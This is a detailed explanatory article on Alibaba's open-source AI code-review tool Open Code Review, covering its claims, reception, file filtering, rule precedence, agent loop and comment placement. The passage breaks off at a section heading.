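# Open Code Review: Alibaba's open-source AI code review tool

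## What did Alibaba release, and why?

Open Code Review is a free command-line program from the Chinese technology group Alibaba that uses a large language model to review changes to source code. A programmer runs it with the command `ocr` and gets comments on specific lines of the change. Ordinary program logic selects the files to read and the rules to apply, and the model assesses the code. Alibaba published the code in May 2026, after its engineers had used an internal predecessor for about two years. The developers' own paper spells the name OpenCodeReview. The tool is unrelated to the coding agent OpenCode, and to optical character recognition, which is what "ocr" more often stands for.

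### Code review and its tools

In code review, programmers read a colleague's changes before those changes go into a product. They look for defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and the reading spreads knowledge of the system through the team. They usually read a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. On hosting services such as GitHub, a programmer submits the diff as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before anyone merges it into the main code.

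*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the paper in which the tool's developers describe and test it, cites Google research that found code review to be a primary bottleneck on developers' output. AI adds to the load because it reduces the work of writing code more than the work of checking it. In December 2026, the head of research and development infrastructure at Alibaba's holding company said AI generated more than 90% of the code in some teams, according to a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网, *阿里控股研发基础设施负责人：部分团队九成以上代码由AI生成*, 2026).

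Programmers have long used static analysers for part of the checking. These programs inspect code without running it and look for fixed patterns, such as a variable used before it has a value. A static analyser gives the same answer every time, but it finds only what somebody has written a pattern for. A large language model can comment on almost anything, including whether a change matches its description, but it can also report faults that do not exist. It processes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers commonly charge by the token. The amount of text it can take in at once, called its context window, is too small for a large repository.

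An agent gets around that limit by fetching text as needed. It is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file search, reads the result and chooses its next step. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How Alibaba’s AI Code Review Assistant Cuts NPE Bugs with Context‑Aware Agents* gives an example from the internal assistant. A change added a method that fetched a project's settings and used the result without checking that there was one. The agent flagged a possible null-pointer error, which occurs when a program tries to use a missing value. The diff alone did not show whether the settings call could return nothing, so the agent searched the repository, found a test file showing that it could, and recommended a check.

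### What goes in and what comes out

In mid-June 2026, the README, or introductory page, of Alibaba's *open-code-review* listed three ways to start a review. A user could submit a single commit (one recorded change), the difference between two branches of a project, or all saved changes in a folder that had not yet been committed. The program takes the diff from Git, the standard system for recording versions of code, and passes the changed files to the model. Working as an agent, the model can open whole files, search the repository and read the diffs of the other changed files. The program outputs review comments, which can include suggested fixes, as plain text or as JSON, a structured format that other programs can process.

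The program comes with its own review rules, which are plain-language checklists of what the model should look for in a given kind of file. InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) lists null-pointer errors and thread safety (whether parts of a program that run at the same time can corrupt each other's data) among the built-in checks. It also lists two common security holes: cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page, and SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

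The download does not include a language model. The user chooses a model for the program to call, known as the backend model, and supplies the address and key of a service that offers it. Any service that follows OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface works, but the setup guide from the model provider Eden AI notes that the model must support function calling, the ability to request a tool in a fixed format. The Apache-2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the program, including in commercial products, as long as they keep the licence and its notices. The program is free, but the model's provider still charges for tokens.

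### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall measure how well such a reviewer performs. Precision is the share of the tool's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of the real problems that it finds. Improving one often lowers the other.

Suppose a change contains ten real problems. Tool A posts eight comments, and four of them each identify a different real problem. Its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%. Tool B posts forty comments and finds eight of the ten problems. Its precision is 8/40, or 20%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%.

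F1 combines the two numbers into their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Tool A scores about 44% and Tool B 32%, whereas an ordinary average would have put B ahead, by 50% to 45%. F1 ranks A higher, even though A misses six problems and B misses two, because B's user has to read 32 false alarms to get the extra four finds. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much harm a missed problem would do, so B may well be the better choice for a payment system.

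In its November 2026 README for *open-code-review*, Alibaba calls F1 the best single number for overall review quality. It acknowledges that the tool has lower recall than general-purpose agents and describes this as a deliberate trade-off for fewer false alarms. In practice nobody has a complete list of the real problems in a change, so tests count matches against a list of accepted comments, called the ground truth. Li and colleagues use a language model to judge whether two comments express the same concern and call the resulting score SEM-F1. They concede that a useful comment missing from the list counts as a false alarm.

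### Three complaints about general-purpose agents

Programmers can get AI code reviews without a special tool. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, have a review command, and users can add "skills", reusable instructions that teach an agent a task. In the README, Alibaba justifies its tool by describing problems with this approach. It says that agents review only some of the files in large changes, and that their comments often land on the wrong line or even in the wrong file. It also says that review quality is unstable because a small change in the wording of the instructions can shift the results considerably, and that instructions in ordinary language are hard to debug.

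Alibaba attributes all three to a lack of hard constraints on the process. An agent asked to review sixty changed files decides for itself which to open, and nothing outside the model checks that it opened them all. Alibaba therefore takes such steps away from the model. Deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, selects the files and matches the rules, and separate components place the comments and check them.

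The diagnosis is plausible, but so far it rests on Alibaba's experience alone. The README gives no figures for how often agents skip files or misplace comments. In the August paper, Li and colleagues measured matched comments, tokens and time, but did not separately count skipped files, misplaced comments or differences between repeated reviews of the same change. Their list of difficulties also differs slightly from the README's three complaints and includes invented findings and the problem of how much surrounding code an agent should read. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter whose team had built a thin wrapper around Claude and Codex wrote that the team had never had the problems Alibaba describes, though that is only one team's experience.

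In the same discussion, a maintainer said that many developers were either paying for similar tools or reviewing with skills, and that the team released the tool to offer something free that used fewer tokens and gave better results. Another commenter presumed that Alibaba built the project because it would rather use its own tools and models than license someone else's. That may explain why the company built a reviewer, but it explains the published version less well, since the sample configuration in the June README points to an Anthropic model.

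### The claims about internal use

Alibaba promotes the tool mainly by citing its record inside the company. Alibaba says the internal assistant served tens of thousands of developers over two years and identified millions of code defects. Press outlets repeated these figures, including Developpez.com in France, under the headline *Open Code Review*.

An Alibaba Cloud Developer article dates the internal deployment to early 2024. It adds that AI now produces more than half of all "effective" review comments and that the volume of AI feedback doubled in a year. Neither the article nor the README explains how defects were counted, what made a comment "effective", or how many of the defects programmers fixed.

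A "defect" could mean any comment the assistant posted, a comment a developer accepted, or one that led to a change in the code. In the developers' own later test, between a quarter and three eighths of the published tool's comments matched the experts' list. If the millions of "defects" are comments posted, the number of real defects could be several times smaller.

The totals support the claim that Alibaba ran the assistant at scale for a long time without abandoning it. They also make it credible that the team had many production records to learn from, which is how Alibaba says it chose the agent's tools. But they don't measure what share of the comments were wrong, how many defects the assistant missed, or how many of the defects it reported would have been caught anyway by a colleague or an automated test. AI feedback could also have doubled simply because the amount of code did.

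The maintainers said on Hacker News that they rewrote the internal tool in Go for the release and left out a few features because of internal dependencies and compliance requirements. The two years of use were therefore of a closely related program, not the exact one the public can download.

### From May to November 2026

The catalogue entry *Open Code Review* dates the release to 18 May 2026, and copies of the repository existed by 21 May. Few outsiders seem to have noticed at first. Around 6 June, SourcePulse's *open-code-review* listed the repository as two weeks old with 2,750 GitHub stars. A few days later, AlternativeTo's *Open Code Review* listed 5,621. The increase coincided with the Hacker News discussion, which had 282 points by 11 June, when The Context published *Alibaba Open-Sources Open Code Review* (2026).

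The program then grew quickly. In July the project held a silver badge from the Open Source Security Foundation, which projects earn by certifying that they follow a list of good practices. OpenSSF's *open-code-review* entry lists more than ten contributors and a policy of supporting only the latest version, with release notes for each version. The August paper has eleven authors, six from Alibaba, four from Nanjing University and one from Peking University. They tested version 1.3.1 and reported that it had higher SEM-F1 scores than Claude Code and Codex.

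Alibaba's November README describes several features that the June version did not. A new command, `ocr scan`, reviews whole files instead of a diff, which suits code that nobody on a team knows well. Users can resume an interrupted review. Ready-made integrations, previously limited to Claude Code and Codex, now include Cursor, Kimi Code and OpenCode. The largest change is delegation mode, in which Open Code Review selects the files and rules and the user's existing coding agent does the reviewing. This mode needs no separate model account, but it bypasses the program's own reviewing agent, so results from the full program may not apply to it.

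Open Code Review had about 45,200 stars on Alibaba's GitHub page in early October, more than the 37,575 of Arthas, the company's tool for diagnosing Java programs. EconoTimes' *Alibaba's Code Review Tool Uses Fewer Tokens but Catches Fewer Issues* (2026) reports 51,009 stars on 14 November and 3,804 forks (copies of the repository made by other users). It also reports 897 new stars in a single day, compared with an average of about 160 a day between the two counts. A star is a one-click bookmark, so these figures show that programmers have heard of the tool, but not how many teams run it.

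### Reception among programmers

The June discussion on Hacker News was lively and mostly sceptical. The most common question was what the tool adds for someone who can already ask Codex for a review in another tab. "We'd need a benchmark to tell," one reader replied. Others argued that a different model should review the code, because it catches what the model that wrote it misses. One participant saw no evidence for this, and another replied with a link to a research paper that supports it. If this is true, a review tool that lets users choose the model has a modest advantage over one that comes with its own.

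The longest argument was about false alarms. One user ran the tool on ten pull requests from a public benchmark and reported recall of about 74%, precision of about 12% and an F1 near 20%. Alibaba claims the opposite pattern, with precision higher than recall, but ten pull requests are a very small sample, and the user suspected that the benchmark's answers were partly a matter of opinion. The user also argued that recall matters more because false positives "are easy to ignore". Several people disagreed sharply, pointing out that somebody has to examine a false alarm to learn that it is false, and that developers who see mostly false alarms stop reading.

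Other complaints were practical. The program failed with OpenAI's GPT-5 models because it always sent a setting that those models reject. A maintainer apologised, said the team had not expected so much attention so soon, and promised to fix the problem while rewriting that component. The fault was evidently gone by August, when the developers tested the tool with GPT-5.5. The built-in rule files were in Chinese, and one reader posted machine translations of the whole set. The language mattered because, as another commenter saw it, the rules were the main thing the tool had to offer. The Context similarly concluded that the tool helps less by finding more bugs than by turning a team's unwritten standards into a check that runs every time.

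Cost was another concern. A commenter whose company had built a comparable reviewer called it "quite a money burner" now that the large providers charge by the token. The user who reported the GPT-5 failure preferred a Codex skill that used an existing subscription. Delegation mode, which was added later, partly addresses the second objection.

The most basic objection was to automated review itself. The commenter with the in-house wrapper was satisfied with its results but did not see it as a substitute for colleagues, because it does not spread knowledge of the code. Another described a "review theater" in which one agent writes the code, a second comments on it, the first responds, and no person reads any of it. The maintainers addressed the fault and explained their reasons for the release, but did not answer this objection.

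## How does it choose the files and the rules?

Before it calls a model, Open Code Review uses ordinary program logic to decide whether to review each changed file and which review rule to send with it. It then starts SubAgents, separate agents that each work on one file or a small group of files. Delegation mode doesn't use SubAgents but still makes both choices, so these decisions affect everyone who uses the tool.

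### The file filter

In the June README, Alibaba describes the filter as a series of checks. The first check that applies to a file determines what happens to it.

1. The program drops binary files, such as images, which have no lines of text to comment on.
2. It drops any file whose path matches a pattern that the user has put under `exclude`.
3. It drops files whose extension is missing from a built-in list of supported types.
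4. It keeps any file whose path matches a pattern that the user has put under `include`, and skips the next check.
5. It drops files that match the built-in exclusion patterns, most of which describe test files.
6. It keeps everything else.

A pattern is a path with wildcards. One asterisk matches any text within a single file or folder name, two asterisks match any number of folders, and braces hold alternatives, so the pattern `lib/**/*.{java,kt}` covers every Java and Kotlin file under `lib`.

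The program applies the user's exclusions first, so it skips a file that matches both an exclusion and an inclusion. It also checks file extensions before the inclusions, so a team that writes in an unsupported language cannot get its files reviewed by adding them to `include`.

Li and colleagues describe another check that is not in the README. The program drops a file when its diff exceeds 80% of the backend model's context window, to leave room for the model's instructions and any code it looks up. With a 200,000-token window, the limit is 160,000 tokens, or roughly 16,000 changed lines at ten tokens a line. Few people write that much in one file by hand, so the limit should mostly catch generated files. With a 32,000-token window, the limit falls to about 2,560 lines, which a large hand-written change could reach.

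This check weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the same pull request always yields the same files and criteria. The limit depends on the model, so the claim holds only while a team keeps the same model or moves to one with a similar context window.

### Test files

The built-in exclusions cover common names for test files in Go, Java, Kotlin, Rust, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python and Ruby. They also cover `oh_modules`, a folder for downloaded packages in HarmonyOS projects. The README doesn't explain why tests are excluded. Skipping them saves tokens, and a bug in a test doesn't directly affect the product's users. But a test that checks nothing, or that someone loosened so that faulty code would pass, can hide a bug in the product itself.

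A SubAgent can open a test file for information while reviewing another file, but it won't comment on the test. This is an awkward fit with the built-in rules, because Li and colleagues list test coverage among the checks in those rules. To judge coverage, the SubAgent has to find the tests itself.

The June list also covers languages unevenly. Pytest, a popular Python test framework, recognises both `orders_test.py` and `test_orders.py` as test files, but the patterns match only the first form. The tool would therefore review the tests of a Python team that uses the second form, but skip a Java team's tests.

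The patterns might also exclude files that should be reviewed. The README describes path matching as case-insensitive. If that applies to the built-in patterns too, `*Test.java` matches `Contest.java`, and the program would skip an ordinary source file because its name ends in "test". A team could restore the file with an inclusion, but only after noticing that it had been skipped.

### Four levels of rules

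A review rule is an entry in a JSON file with two fields, a path pattern and the text the model will receive. The text can range from one sentence to a long checklist. According to Li and colleagues, a rule for a statically typed language might cover thread safety and common mistakes with frameworks, while a rule for files that configure automated builds might cover their syntax and the handling of passwords and keys.

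The program looks for a matching rule at four levels. It first checks the file that the user names on the command line with `--rule`, if there is one. It then checks the project's `.opencodereview/rule.json`, which a team can store in the repository so that everyone gets the same rules. The third level is a file of the same name in the user's home directory, meant for personal preferences across projects. The program's built-in rules come last. Within a level, the program reads the entries from top to bottom and uses the first one whose pattern matches. It moves to the next level only if nothing matches.

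The user has to list specific entries first for this to give each file the most specific rule that applies, as Li and colleagues write that it does. If a project's file begins with a general rule for `**/*.java` and has a stricter one for `payments/**/*.java` further down, the program never reaches the stricter rule. A general project rule also takes precedence over a more specific rule in the user's home directory.

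The `include` and `exclude` lists are in the same files as the rules. The program searches level by level for each file's rule, but it uses only the lists from the highest level that has any. Suppose a project excludes `vendor/**`, a folder of other people's code, and a programmer runs a review with a personal file that excludes only `docs/**`. The program then ignores the project's exclusion and sends any changes under `vendor` to the model.

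The paper describes two ways to handle a file that both a user's rule and a built-in rule cover. In replace mode, the default, the user's text replaces the built-in text. In merge mode, the program joins the two into one document. The June README does not mention merge mode, so someone who learned the format there would have no reason to expect a new rule to replace the built-in one.

Once it has a rule, the program fills in a template with the rule's text, the file's diff, a list of the other changed files and any background the user supplied. For a review of a single commit, it uses the commit message as background.

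Alibaba argues that using code to select the rules keeps the model's attention on what is relevant, and is more predictable than describing all the rules to an agent and letting it choose. The second claim is true almost by definition, since a fixed match ensures that the model receives the intended text. However, the model can still ignore an item on the checklist or apply it badly.

### A worked example

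The June README contains two sample rules. Under the first, new methods in files matching `force-api/**/*.java` must check that required parameters are not null. Under the second, the model looks for SQL injection, wrong parameters and missing closing tags in files matching `**/*mapper*.xml`, which connect Java code to a database.

Suppose a team stores these two rules in its project file and sets no inclusions or exclusions. A programmer then submits a pull request with six changed files: a Java service, its test, a database mapper, two translation files and a logo.

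| File | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `force-api/src/main/java/OrderService.java` | Reviewed | Null checks on required parameters |
| `force-api/src/test/java/OrderServiceTest.java` | Dropped as a test file | None |
| `force-api/src/main/resources/OrderMapper.xml` | Reviewed | SQL injection, parameters and closing tags |
| `force-api/src/main/resources/message_en.properties` | Reviewed | No sample rule matches, so a lower level applies |
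| `force-api/src/main/resources/message_zh.properties` | Reviewed | The same as for the English file |
| `force-api/src/main/resources/logo.png` | Dropped as a binary file | None |

The program reviews four of the six files. The README does not list the supported extensions, but `.properties` is presumably one of them, because Alibaba uses a pair of `.properties` files with these names to illustrate another feature. `OrderMapper.xml` matches the second rule only because matching ignores case.

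The sample rule for the Java service is a single sentence about null values, but in replace mode, the default, it replaces the whole built-in Java checklist. The model may still detect a thread-safety problem because of its training, but the rule doesn't mention thread safety. A team that wants to add one check is better off using merge mode or copying the built-in text into its own rule.

The test file also matches the first rule's pattern, but the filter has already dropped it, and matching a rule does not add a file to the review.

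Long checklists make `rule.json` hard to read because each one has to fit inside a JSON text field. In *feat*, the contributor zephyrq-z (2026) proposed keeping the checklists in separate documents and putting only their paths in the rule file. If a document were missing, the program would log a warning and leave the path in place. The model would then receive something like `docs/sql-rules.md` as its entire checklist. It would review those files without usable criteria, and only someone who read the log would know.

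Open Code Review itself commented on the proposal when the contributor submitted it. One comment was that a link inside the rules folder could make the program read a file elsewhere on the machine. Another was that the program gave no warning when a user turned the feature on but left the path empty. The contributor changed the code in response to both.

### What does an inclusion do?

The README and the paper contradict each other on what `include` does. In the README, an `include` pattern only exempts matching files from the built-in exclusions, and files that match no pattern go through the remaining checks as usual. In the paper, once a user defines any inclusions, "only matching files pass". The paper also puts this step before the extension check and the built-in exclusions.

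The difference could decide whether a review happens. Suppose the team in the example wants its Java tests reviewed and adds `**/src/test/java/**/*.java` to `include`. According to the README, the program now reviews five files, the original four plus the test. According to the paper, the `include` pattern first removes every file except the test, and the built-in exclusions then remove the test, leaving nothing to review.

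The README is the better guide to the June program because it explicitly rules out the other reading and because users configured the tool from it. The paper compresses the whole filter into a few clauses, so it may describe the step loosely. It may also describe a different version.

The README's sample includes `src/main/**/*.java`, where Java projects keep their ordinary source code. The program would review nearly all of those files anyway, so the line exempts almost none from the built-in exclusions. A reader who saw only the sample would probably mistake the line for a list of the files to review.

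Experience with other tools could add to the confusion. In CodeRabbit, an AI review service, inclusions do limit the review to matching files. Its documentation warns that excluding all JSON files while including `package.json` leaves nothing to review, because the inclusion removes every other file and the exclusion removes `package.json`. According to the README, the same patterns in Open Code Review would remove only the JSON files.

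Li and colleagues write in their paper that the built-in exclusions remove generated code, but the June list has no pattern for it, and the README's sample configuration explicitly excludes a `generated` folder.

In its November README, Alibaba no longer explains the filter and instead refers users to a separate documentation site for the rules.

### One SubAgent per file, or one per group?

The two accounts also differ on how the program divides the work. According to both the June and November READMEs, it bundles related files and gives each bundle to one SubAgent. Their example is `message_en.properties` and `message_zh.properties`, the English and Chinese versions of the same messages. Li and colleagues describe one SubAgent per file and do not mention bundles. The options in the June README fit the paper better, since they set the number of "concurrent file reviews" (eight by default)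 and the number of tool calls "per file".

For the pull request in the example, the paper's design would start four SubAgents. With bundling, the program would start three if it grouped only the translation files.

For example, suppose the programmer adds a message to the English translation file but forgets to add it to the Chinese one. Each file is valid by itself, so the mistake is visible only when the two are compared. A SubAgent with both files can compare them from the start. A SubAgent with only the English file has a list showing that the Chinese file also changed and a tool for reading that file's diff, but the model has to decide to use the tool. This leaves the model partly in charge of which files to look at, which Alibaba wanted to avoid.

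Li and colleagues defend the file as the unit of review, calling it a compromise. A single agent that reads the entire change keeps the overall picture, but its cost grows with the size of the change and irrelevant text crowds its context. Smaller units, such as single functions, can be reviewed in parallel but split up changes that belong together. Bundling files that only make sense together would be a sensible refinement. The paper does not compare the alternatives, so the effect of either choice on the results is unknown.

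The program may bundle a few special cases that the paper leaves out for simplicity. But neither README explains how the program decides that two files belong together, so a team should not count on bundling for anything beyond translation files.

### Does it catch every important change?

Alibaba says in both READMEs that precise file selection ensures "no important change is missed". The program sends every file that passes the filter to a SubAgent, however long the list is, which addresses the complaint about agents skipping files.

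The filter checks a file's type, path and size, but not what the change does, so it can drop important changes. For example, it would drop a one-line edit that switches off a security check if the file had an unsupported extension.

Fixed selection also makes mistakes repeat, so running the review again doesn't help as it would with an agent whose selection varies. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of overlooking any given file in each review, independently of other reviews. The chance that it overlooks a particular file three times in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a faulty pattern excludes that file, Open Code Review will miss it in every review until somebody corrects the pattern.

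A faulty pattern is easier to find and repair than an agent's random mistakes because it gives the same result every time. A team can find it with a single check and fix it with one line, whereas an agent that skips a file at random may leave no trace, and the next run may look fine. Fixed patterns are therefore worth using for a team that checks them. A team that takes Alibaba's claim literally could be worse off than with an erratic agent, because it would have a permanent gap and no reason to look for it.

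Somebody also has to check changes to the rule file. The project's version is in the repository, so a pull request can edit it, and one new exclusion could remove a folder from all later reviews.

The guarantee is weaker in delegation mode, because the user's own coding agent reads the code. Alibaba says in its November README that the accompanying instructions include coverage requirements, but the agent will work through the whole list only if the model follows them.

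### Reviews that select no files

In September 2026, a user reported that automated runs of Open Code Review had selected no files and still returned success. Under the default settings, the tool should select no files when a pull request changes only images and Java tests. But an empty selection is a problem if the pull request changes source code and all of it is excluded because a pattern is wrong or the tool compared the wrong two versions.

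Such a run is easy to mistake for a clean review. In OpenCodeReview's example for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running checks automatically, a review that finds issues posts comments beside the code, and one that finds none posts "No comments generated. Looks good to me." on the pull request. The example describes no separate outcome for a review that examined nothing, so a programmer who sees that message, or just a green tick, cannot tell whether the model read any files.

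The security company Ionix (2026) had a related problem with reviews that used OpenAI's Codex. It always installed the latest version, until an update made reviews fail across its repositories. Ionix now uses a fixed version and counts a review as successful only if a program can parse its output. That check would catch a crash but might miss a review that selected no files, since a report with no comments can still be well formed. A team would also need to check how many files the review covered.

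The November README mentions no option that makes a run fail when it selects nothing, but the full list of options is on the documentation site. The command `ocr review --preview` lists the files that a review would cover without calling the model, so it uses no tokens. A user can compare that list with the full list of changed files from `git diff --name-only`. For the pull request in the example, the preview should show four of the six files. Delegation mode has its own version, `ocr delegate preview`.

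A team can also use the preview to check whether the README or the paper is right about inclusions in its installed version. The team adds one inclusion for its tests and runs the preview again. The README is right if the tests are added to the list, and the paper is right if the other files disappear.

A second command, `ocr rules check`, takes a file's path and shows which rule applies to it. This is the only easy way to spot some mistakes, because the program skips a missing rule file without showing an error. For example, if a team saved its rules as `rules.json` instead of `rule.json`, the program would review its code under other rules.

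Both commands show what the program is set to do. They don't show whether a SubAgent finished its work, and the June version stops a task after ten minutes by default. An automated check could still prevent the failure reported in September by running the preview first and stopping with an error if the list is empty even though the change contains source files.

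## How does the agent examine a file and place its comments?

After choosing the files and rules, Open Code Review starts a SubAgent for each file or small group of files. The SubAgent's model decides what to look up and what to report. The program limits which tools the model can call and how long it can continue, and it works out which line each comment belongs to.

### The review loop

Each SubAgent runs a ReAct loop, a common agent design whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". In each round, the model writes a thought about what it knows so far and calls a tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result, known as an observation, to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and begins the next round. The loop normally ends when the model calls the `task_done` tool.

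The SubAgent starts with general instructions and the template containing its diff and rule. It does not start with the complete file or the other files' diffs. A diff usually shows only a few unchanged lines around each change, so the model often has to read more before it can judge a change inside a long function.

By default, up to eight SubAgents run at once, each with its own conversation. Running them in parallel shortens the wait for a large pull request, and the separate conversations keep code from one file out of the review of another. However, the SubAgents don't share what they find. If five changed files call the same helper function, each file's SubAgent may read it separately, and the user pays for all five readings.

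### The six tools

The agent has six tools. Li and colleagues limit how much text each search or read can return, so that no single call fills the context window.

| Tool | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `file_read` | Reads a file, or a range of its lines | 500 lines per call |
| `file_find` | Finds files by a word in their names | 100 results |
| `code_search` | Searches the repository for a text pattern | 100 matches, 10 seconds |
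| `file_read_diff` | Shows the diff of another changed file | Returns only that diff |
| `code_comment` | Submits a review comment | No stated limit |
| `task_done` | Ends the review | Ends the loop |

None of these tools can change a file or run code, so if the agent suspects that a change breaks a test, it can't run the test to check.

The developers give two accounts of where the agent's set of tools came from. In the README, Alibaba says the team analysed records of tool calls from production, including how often agents called each tool and how often they repeated a call. Li and colleagues describe an analysis of how expert reviewers look for information when they read real diffs. The call records only show what agents did with the tools they had, which may not be what a good reviewer would want to know. The team may have done both analyses, but neither account includes the analysis itself.

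Users can change which tools the agent has. The June version accepts a custom tool configuration through `--tools`, and a later version of Alibaba's README describes how to connect outside tools through MCP, a standard interface between models and other software. Connecting many outside tools loosens the restriction that Li and colleagues defend.

### Tracing a changed return value

Suppose a pull request changes the method `findDiscount` in `DiscountService.java` so that it returns null (no value) instead of zero for a customer without a discount. A careful review might take five rounds.

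1. The agent calls `file_read` on the lines around the method and sees that its description still promises a number.
2. It calls `code_search` for `findDiscount(` and gets three matches: the method itself, a test and a line in `InvoiceBuilder.java`.
3. It calls `file_read` on that part of `InvoiceBuilder.java`, where the code subtracts the discount from the price without checking for null. The file is not on the list of changed files, so the pull request has not updated this caller.
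4. It calls `code_comment` to report that invoices will fail for customers without a discount. It quotes the changed line and suggests returning zero.
5. It calls `task_done`.

If `InvoiceBuilder.java` had been on the list, the agent could have used `file_read_diff` to see whether the programmer had already adapted it.

The diff alone would not have revealed the problem, because the new line is valid Java and returning null is often reasonable. But nothing makes the agent take these steps. The model might treat the change as deliberate and stop after the first round.

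The search can also fail because `code_search` looks for text. It would miss code that reaches the method under another name, and with a common name such as `get(`, it might return 100 irrelevant matches before the relevant caller.

### Limits on a long review

Each round uses more tokens than the one before because the model receives the whole conversation again. If the conversation starts at 6,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, the model reads 6,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. That is 50,000 tokens for the five rounds above and 1,050,000 for thirty, or 21 times as many tokens for six times as many rounds. Providers often charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the increase in cost but doesn't eliminate it.

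Open Code Review stops a SubAgent after 30 rounds by default. Li and colleagues call this number a practical trade-off, high enough for the SubAgent to follow callers and check tests in other files. A user can raise the limit with `--max-tools` but can't lower it, so a team can't use the option to make reviews cheaper.

A model can also waste rounds by writing text without calling a tool. According to Li and colleagues, after three such rounds in a row the program tells the model to act or finish. *【WIP】feat* (2026), a June pull request by the contributor css521, proposed the command for reviewing whole files and moved the loop into a package that both kinds of review could use. In that version, the program instead sent a reminder after every round without a tool call, and it counted a round as empty only when its tool calls returned nothing useful. Open Code Review automatically reviewed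 the pull request and flagged that a model that only wrote text could use up every round. The developers may have changed this before they tested version 1.3.1.

The third control is compression. When the conversation reaches 60% of the context window, the program starts summarising part of it in the background. At 80%, it pauses the review until the summary is ready. In both cases it keeps the opening instructions and the most recent exchanges, and replaces the middle with a structured summary.

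How soon this happens depends mainly on the backend model. A full 500-line read adds about 5,000 tokens, at ten tokens a line. Starting from 6,000 tokens, an agent with a 200,000-token window would need 23 such reads to fill 60% of it. With a 32,000-token window, it would reach 60% after three reads and 80% after four. A team using a model with a small window would therefore get reviews in which the agent often works from summaries of code, which can easily omit an important line.

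Compression also works poorly with the file filter, which accepts diffs of up to 80% of the window. A diff that takes up 70% exceeds the first threshold before the agent reads anything. The diff presumably belongs to the protected opening, in which case summarising the rest can free very little space.

The automatic review of css521's pull request found a more serious problem. If the call that produced the summary failed, the program kept only the first two messages and discarded everything the agent had read since. So a brief fault at the model provider could erase most of a review's evidence while the review continued. css521 wrote that the move didn't change ordinary reviews, so the released program probably had the same flaw at the time. A later version may have fixed it.

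### Attaching a comment to a line

With each comment, Open Code Review's agent submits a short quotation of the relevant code instead of a line number, and the program tries up to three times to find the quotation. The tool works this way because language models are poor at counting lines, and Alibaba lists misplaced comments among its complaints about general-purpose agents.

To place a comment, the tool first looks for the code that the comment refers to in the new side of the diff, which shows the changed sections as they appear after the change. If it finds the code there, it takes the line number from the diff. If not, it searches the complete file, which covers comments about code that the change didn't touch. If that fails too, it uses a language model to pick out the right passage from the surrounding code.

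The first two attempts use ordinary text matching, so they never attach a comment to a line that does not contain the quoted code. But the agent must still quote the right code, and that code must be distinctive. In the discount example, `return null;` alone could match several places in the file. Quoting the line above it as well would probably identify the right one.

Comments on deleted code are harder to place. If a pull request removes a null check, the removed line isn't in the new side of the diff and may no longer be anywhere in the file. The agent has to quote a neighbouring line that remains, or leave the placement to the third attempt, in which a model again decides where the comment goes.

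The program puts comments without a location in the general summary. In the review of css521's pull request, it attached all 12 of its comments to lines. This is only one review, and a comment with a line number can still be on the wrong line. In delegation mode, the user's own coding agent places the comments, so this safeguard does not apply.

### Why the agent has no shell

Many coding agents can use a shell, a program that runs typed commands, such as bash on Linux. This one flexible tool lets an agent search files, combine and filter the results, and run tests.

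Li and colleagues give two reasons for withholding shell access from the agent. Shell commands can return a lot of redundant text, which uses up tokens. An agent can also write almost any command, so its path through the code may vary more from one review to the next. They cite earlier research for both points, but the two main studies only partly support the argument.

For the second point they cite *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), in which Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. Each model did each task ten times, which produced 1,140 records. Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tool calls was in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "search, read, comment" and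 "search, read, read, comment" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

The average similarity was 0.87. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order, but they varied more in the arguments they used, such as search terms and dates, whose overlap averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final answers were identical word for word. Success was related to differences in the sequence of tool calls but had no clear relation to differences in the arguments. Where the sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were least alike.

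This is good evidence that agents vary, but not that a shell makes them vary more, because every agent had the same ten simulated tools and none had a shell. If anything, the results show that agents still vary considerably with a small, fixed set of tools. The finding that better fits Alibaba's design is that agents were less consistent on vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", than on specific ones, with argument overlap of 0.52 against 0.72. A specific review rule might therefore do more than a short list of tools to make reviews consistent, though nobody has tested this for Open Code Review.

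Li and colleagues rely on *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) for what they say about tokens. *SWE-Effi* tested five programs for fixing software, each with three language models, on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues that an agent has to fix. It uses the term "token snowball" for the growth of a conversation in which the program appends every response to the next request.

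By their figures, SWE-agent, which has access to a shell, made an average of 181 model calls and read 8.1 million tokens per issue with GPT-4o-mini, but fixed only 10% of the issues. AutoCodeRover, which searches code with specialised tools, read about 277,000 tokens per issue with the same model and fixed 12%. With Llama-3.3-70B, AutoCodeRover read more than SWE-agent (416,000 tokens versus 194,000) and fixed more than twice as many issues.

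The programs differed in much more than their tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a shell. Fan and colleagues also show the snowball effect in AutoCodeRover and attribute it to the way programs accumulate history. Open Code Review accumulates history too. Its output limits make each addition smaller, but its round limit and compression address the cause more directly, and an agent with a shell could also use those two measures.

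The round limit has the strongest support in the study. With SWE-agent and GPT-4o-mini, failed attempts used about 8.9 million tokens on average and successful ones about 1.9 million, because stuck agents kept going. A stuck review agent could run up costs in the same way.

### The case for fewer restrictions

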